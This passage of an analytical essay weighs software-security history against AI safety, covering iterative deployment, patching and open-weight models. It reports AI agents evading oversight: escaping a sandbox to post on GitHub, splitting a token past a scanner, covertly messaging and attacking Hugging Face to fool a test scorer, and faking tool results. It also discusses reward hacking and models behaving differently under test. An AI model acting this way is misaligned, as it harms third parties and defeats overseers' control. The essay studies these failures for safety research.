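| SQL injection and XSS in Google's code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Memory-safety bugs in Android's Rust code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Nearly closed |
| AutoRun worms | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Nearly closed |
| Copies of known abuse images | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Nearly closed on platforms that check |
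| Office macros from the internet | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Nearly closed, but attackers moved |
| SQL injection elsewhere | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Persists |
| Memory-safety bugs in C and C++ | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Contained |
| Email spam | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Contained |
| Hate speech | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Contained at best |
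| Harmful recommendations | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | No | Partly | No | No | So far | Yes | Contained |
| Misaligned behaviour | No | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | So far | Partly | Unsettled |

A failure is survivable if society recovers and the maker gets another chance, even though some victims may suffer terribly.

All the harms that were eliminated or nearly eliminated had a fault that a machine could check for and a fix that stopped new faults. These two conditions may be the same, because a compiler that can detect a mistake can also reject code that contains it.

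Almost all the failures in the software record were survivable. Spam, worms and stolen databases did a great deal of harm, but engineers could always try something else afterwards. The record therefore can't show what happens when an early failure is final, which is the main point in dispute about misaligned AI.

It is also easy to find six conditions that fit a dozen cases when the outcomes are already known. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has tested software security for a living since 2000, is a partial check. The tester spent years looking for ways to make it impossible for programmers to introduce whole kinds of flaw, and found them for roughly 80% of web application vulnerabilities. One client had the same XSS flaw every year because its programmers kept filtering out the latest attack instead of converting the text correctly. The best predictor of an organisation's security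 flaws was how strongly its leaders supported security work. This is one person's experience, but it supports the view that stopping new faults and rewarding whoever fixes them are important.

### Cases that fit badly

AutoRun worms nearly died out even though the update never reached every computer, because the computers it missed gradually went out of use. Retiring old systems can therefore make up for incomplete control, if people can wait that long.

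The campaign against sellers of counterfeit software worked by blocking their card payments, for which they had no good substitute. It didn't repair any fault in email. Blocking a route that opponents can't replace may sometimes be enough, even if the underlying fault remains.

Facebook controlled every copy of its program and had a promising fix for its promotion of heavily reshared posts. But the company did not stand to gain from the fix, and the lack of that one condition was enough to keep it from applying the fix widely.

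No outside opponent was working against the fix for GPT-4o's sycophancy, and OpenAI could replace the faulty version for everyone in about a day. But the earlier version it restored was still sycophantic. OpenAI could measure flattery on a set of prompts, but it had no test that could rule it out in every conversation.

The same gap exists for misaligned behaviour in general. Nobody can yet write a program that reliably predicts from a model's weights whether the model will deceive someone.

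### The case for learning through use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for releasing models in stages and learning from each one, which the company calls iterative deployment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves gradually, so each model is a fair guide to the next.
2. Real use reveals faults that theory and testing miss.
3. Developers can correct those faults, and society can adapt, before much more capable models arrive.
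4. Releasing models in stages therefore makes later models safer.

OpenAI once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, and initially withheld its GPT-2 model partly for that reason. It now expects a series of steps, although it admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The argument depends on how much those lessons carry over.

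According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this reasoning misplaces the burden of proof by favouring release unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

The best example of learning through use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff trying out a model that could work alone for long periods told it to post some benchmark results only on Slack, the company's chat program. The benchmark's instructions called for posting on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them there. On another task, a scanner blocked the model for using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them later, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

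OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged the misbehaviour they missed to be minor. It saw no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access. OpenAI was judging its own work, and only its staff had used the model, but the episode is an example of the correction process described in the argument.

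Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the pace at which organisations adopt new tools:

1. Where mistakes are costly, organisations take years or decades to hand work over to AI.
2. Before anyone trusts a system with important decisions, it has to prove reliable in less important ones.
3. A system that badly misreads its instructions would fail there, where the damage is small.

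They regard a model that behaves well only until it has power as an important engineering problem, but not as a reason to abandon this approach. Their argument is persuasive about power that people choose to hand over, but it is less relevant to power that a model takes for itself.

### When trial and error stops working

Engineers who improve a design by trial and error have to see what went wrong. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes several situations in which they can't. In one, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have the same problems as before.

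Wentworth thinks that training on human ratings does something similar, correcting the faults that raters notice and favouring behaviour whose faults they overlook. Developers may also not know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the harm it did to people became clear only after decades of widespread use. Some goals are also hard to measure. A developer can easily count how often a model persuades people, but not how often it helps them work out what is true.

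He concludes that researchers should concentrate on situations where trial and error fails, because we would probably survive the others anyway. That is a reason to prioritize those situations, not evidence about how likely they are. Late or incomplete feedback can also still be useful. OpenAI's users approved of individual flattering answers, but many noticed the pattern within days.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, identified a problem with patching even the faults that developers can see. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website that explained such ideas, gives the argument:

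1. A system looks for whatever action best serves its goal.
2. A patch penalises that action but leaves the goal alone.
3. The next-best action is often very similar to the one the developer penalised.

Suppose a programming agent earns points for passing tests. Editing the tests is worth 100 points, deleting them 99, copying a stored answer 97 and honest work 60. The developer has to block all three cheats, plus any unknown cheat worth more than 60, before honest work earns the most points. The developer could instead change what earns points, but would then have to specify honest work well enough to reward it.

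*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers a possible solution, in which an AI learns the general rule behind a series of patches. A child who hears "don't break the white vase" and then "don't break the black vase" will probably leave the blue one alone too. Retraining sometimes generalises like this, especially when it covers a wide range of situations, but developers can't yet predict how far.

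Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would be able to stop people from correcting it, and would have reason to.
2. Developers can test their methods only on AI that lacks this ability.
3. Methods that work on weaker AI will probably fail on AI that has it.
4. That failure would kill everyone, so nobody would get to try again.

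One of Yudkowsky and Soares's comparisons is to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. Their argument depends most on its third premise. Someone could accept that the first failure past a certain point would be final and still think that earlier failures teach developers how to avoid it. OpenAI's argument depends on those lessons carrying over, and Yudkowsky and Soares's depends on the opposite. No experiment on today's models can settle which is right.

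*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, written in response to a challenge from Wentworth, explores a middle position in which developers might start with an AI that usually accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that always does. Even its author thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and probably fail.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

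On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published its account of fixing the long-running model. The same day, it found that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the attack began. The company was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before, and some tasks were impossible. Each agent had to work alone and without internet access, but all could install software through a shared internal service. The agents found ways to use this service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

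Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on another company. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

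OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month one of the company's teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant the team's discovery was. Their staff blocked one known route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

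This is close to what Yudkowsky's argument predicts. It isn't a clean test, though, because OpenAI had repaired a service rather than retrained a model, and the agents still had the same incentive to cheat.

The incident also poses a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The agents obtained internet access during a test meant to show what they could do before anyone trusted them. OpenAI had not decided that they were reliable enough to have it.

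OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In response, it isolated the weights of the model most responsible and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in tests like this one. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

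Some of the protection already existed. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, and that its latest monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these estimates in hindsight, after using what it learned from the attack to improve the monitor.

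It is less clear that the lessons improved the next model. GPT-6 Astra, released after the incident, attacked more often in AISI's simulations than two earlier OpenAI models, although it usually thought its surroundings were fake. Still, OpenAI seems to have improved its monitoring and containment more than its models' behaviour.

### Is a misaligned model an adversary?

Some alignment researchers think computer security is the wrong comparison. They argue that security is hard because intelligent opponents look for the one flaw a defender missed, and that a model would do this to its developer only if alignment had already failed. Until then, they say, the developer needs the ordinary reliability expected of a search engine and can tolerate rare mistakes.

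One reply is that the search can happen without anyone intending it. Wentworth points out that large organisations hide problems even when no employee sets out to, because "selection pressure suffices". Training similarly strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, which may include exploiting mistakes in the scoring. The developer then faces something like an adaptive adversary, even though the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

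The Hugging Face attack shows that slight misalignment can create a security problem. The agents spent days looking for security holes because they wanted to pass a test, and they showed no sign of wanting to hurt OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they examined contained faked results from the agents' tools, mostly small trials of a new technique. Wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

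The objection is right that alignment has to fail first, but the failure can be as ordinary as cheating on a test, which developers already see often.

The comparison with security also understates what developers can do. They can read much of a model's reasoning, run the same model thousands of times and change its weights, none of which an email provider can do to a spammer. The agents were not united against their developer either. A few refused to join the attack, and some took destructive steps to stop the theft of private data.

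Software reliability is the better comparison for a fault like sycophancy, but software security is better when a model has a strong incentive to finish a task, enough skill to get around restrictions, and plenty of time.

### Building safety in from the start

If patches lead to an arms race, developers might do better to change how they build models. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare safety training with the long effort to protect programs written in C and C++. Their argument has three main steps:

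1. Defenders can't win an arms race if new attacks cost much less than new defences.
2. Safety training is in this position, because a new jailbreak takes little effort and each defence covers only some attacks.
3. Programmers escaped the same problem by using languages that rule out memory-safety bugs, so AI developers should look for designs with similar guarantees.

Williams-King and colleagues are a little too harsh in saying that the older defences had little success. Hardening made exploits much more expensive, although it never removed the bugs. The second step of their argument has also weakened since they wrote, because experts now need hours rather than minutes to jailbreak the best-defended models.

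They cite NASA as evidence that exceptional care can work. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program, or $75 per line, and got the error rate down to 0.01 per thousand lines, which is about four errors in the whole program. At the rates they give for ordinary professional software, a program that size would have 6,000 to 20,000 errors. Few companies would pay as much per line as NASA did.

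For AI, they favour systems that prove mathematically that a proposed action is safe, so that simple software could check the proof. But they acknowledge that the proof would have to cover things like human intentions, which are hard to define mathematically. The first condition matters here too, because a machine can't check for a fault that nobody can state.

A narrower guarantee can still be useful. Rust prevents certain memory errors without proving that a program does what its users want. The CaMeL design similarly stops text in an email from adding steps to an assistant's plan, without needing a definition of good behaviour. Several guarantees like these could rule out some of the worst actions of a misaligned model.

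However, ordinary software has to enforce these limits, and it has bugs. OpenAI had tested the sandbox that its agents escaped, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. Containing a capable model therefore depends partly on fixing the kinds of flaws that software makers have struggled with for decades.

### Rollback in hours, or no recall at all

Developers of hosted models can act faster than most software makers could. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, while some popular websites still hadn't patched Heartbleed after nearly two months. If every earlier version has the same fault, the developer can shut the model down instead.

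No one can do either with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies that make closed models may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so their lead is probably longer.

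Other measures give similar gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

A few months is little time to find a fault, understand it and develop a remedy. In the Hugging Face case, 68 days passed between the first message an agent left and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, which is nearly three-quarters of a 93-day lead.

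An open-weight model with the same abilities won't necessarily have the same faults, because faults depend on how its developer trained it. Most users will also move to newer models eventually, as they moved on from Windows XP. But anyone who prefers the old model can keep running it with its faults unfixed.

Testing is less reliable for models than for most software because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The closest parallel is malware that checks whether it is running on a simulated computer, which security analysts often use to study malware. Williams-King and colleagues describe malware that looks for signs of a simulation, such as an unusually small hard drive, and stays harmless if it finds them. Analysts have learned to make their simulations more realistic, and AI developers are trying to do the same with their tests.

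### What would make a failure unsurvivable?

Several things limited the damage from the Hugging Face attack, and each could be different next time. The agents' goal was a test score, so they had no reason to avoid shutdown once the test was over. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and many stopped when their runs ended on 12 July. They hid their plans more from the scorer than from people, so investigators could read most of what they wrote. Hugging Face cut off their access by 13 July, and OpenAI says they obtained only limited private data.

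A failure would be much harder to reverse if the agents had copied their own weights to computers outside the developer's control. It would also be harder if they had hidden their reasoning from people, or attacked something that can't be restored from a backup, such as a hospital during an emergency. The experts quoted by Defense One (2026) warned that future attacks could be much more serious than the July break-ins.

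Speed may matter as much as intent. People can correct a failure only if they notice and stop it before the damage becomes permanent. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. If permanent damage had been possible within a week, OpenAI's response would have come too late. The new 30-minute rule would leave far more time to respond, but only if the monitor detects the attack.

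Security specialists already plan for failures of this kind. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) notes that they accept some break-ins as unavoidable, so they also work on detecting and limiting them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends several layers of defence, so that safety never depends on a single layer.

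If four layers each fail 10% of the time, independently of the others, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. But a single cause can defeat several at once. Ee and colleagues describe an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. The accident disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only the last prevented an explosion. A model that is good at finding security holes could get past several layers that all depend on software.

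Learning from failures also requires surviving enough of them. *Security Mindset* notes that the software industry saw a great many examples of XSS before people understood the correct fix. If each serious AI failure had a 0.1% chance of being unrecoverable, we would have about a 90% chance of surviving a hundred of them. At 1%, that would drop to 37%.

Failures are less risky in weak models, which can do little damage. This favours finding and studying as many failures as possible while models are still weak. After the July break-in, the research nonprofit METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. The difference in risk also favours more caution as models become capable of greater harm, even if every earlier correction has worked.

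OpenAI accepts part of this in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which says that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It would have to recognise that shift from tests and forecasts, because a failure might reveal it too late.
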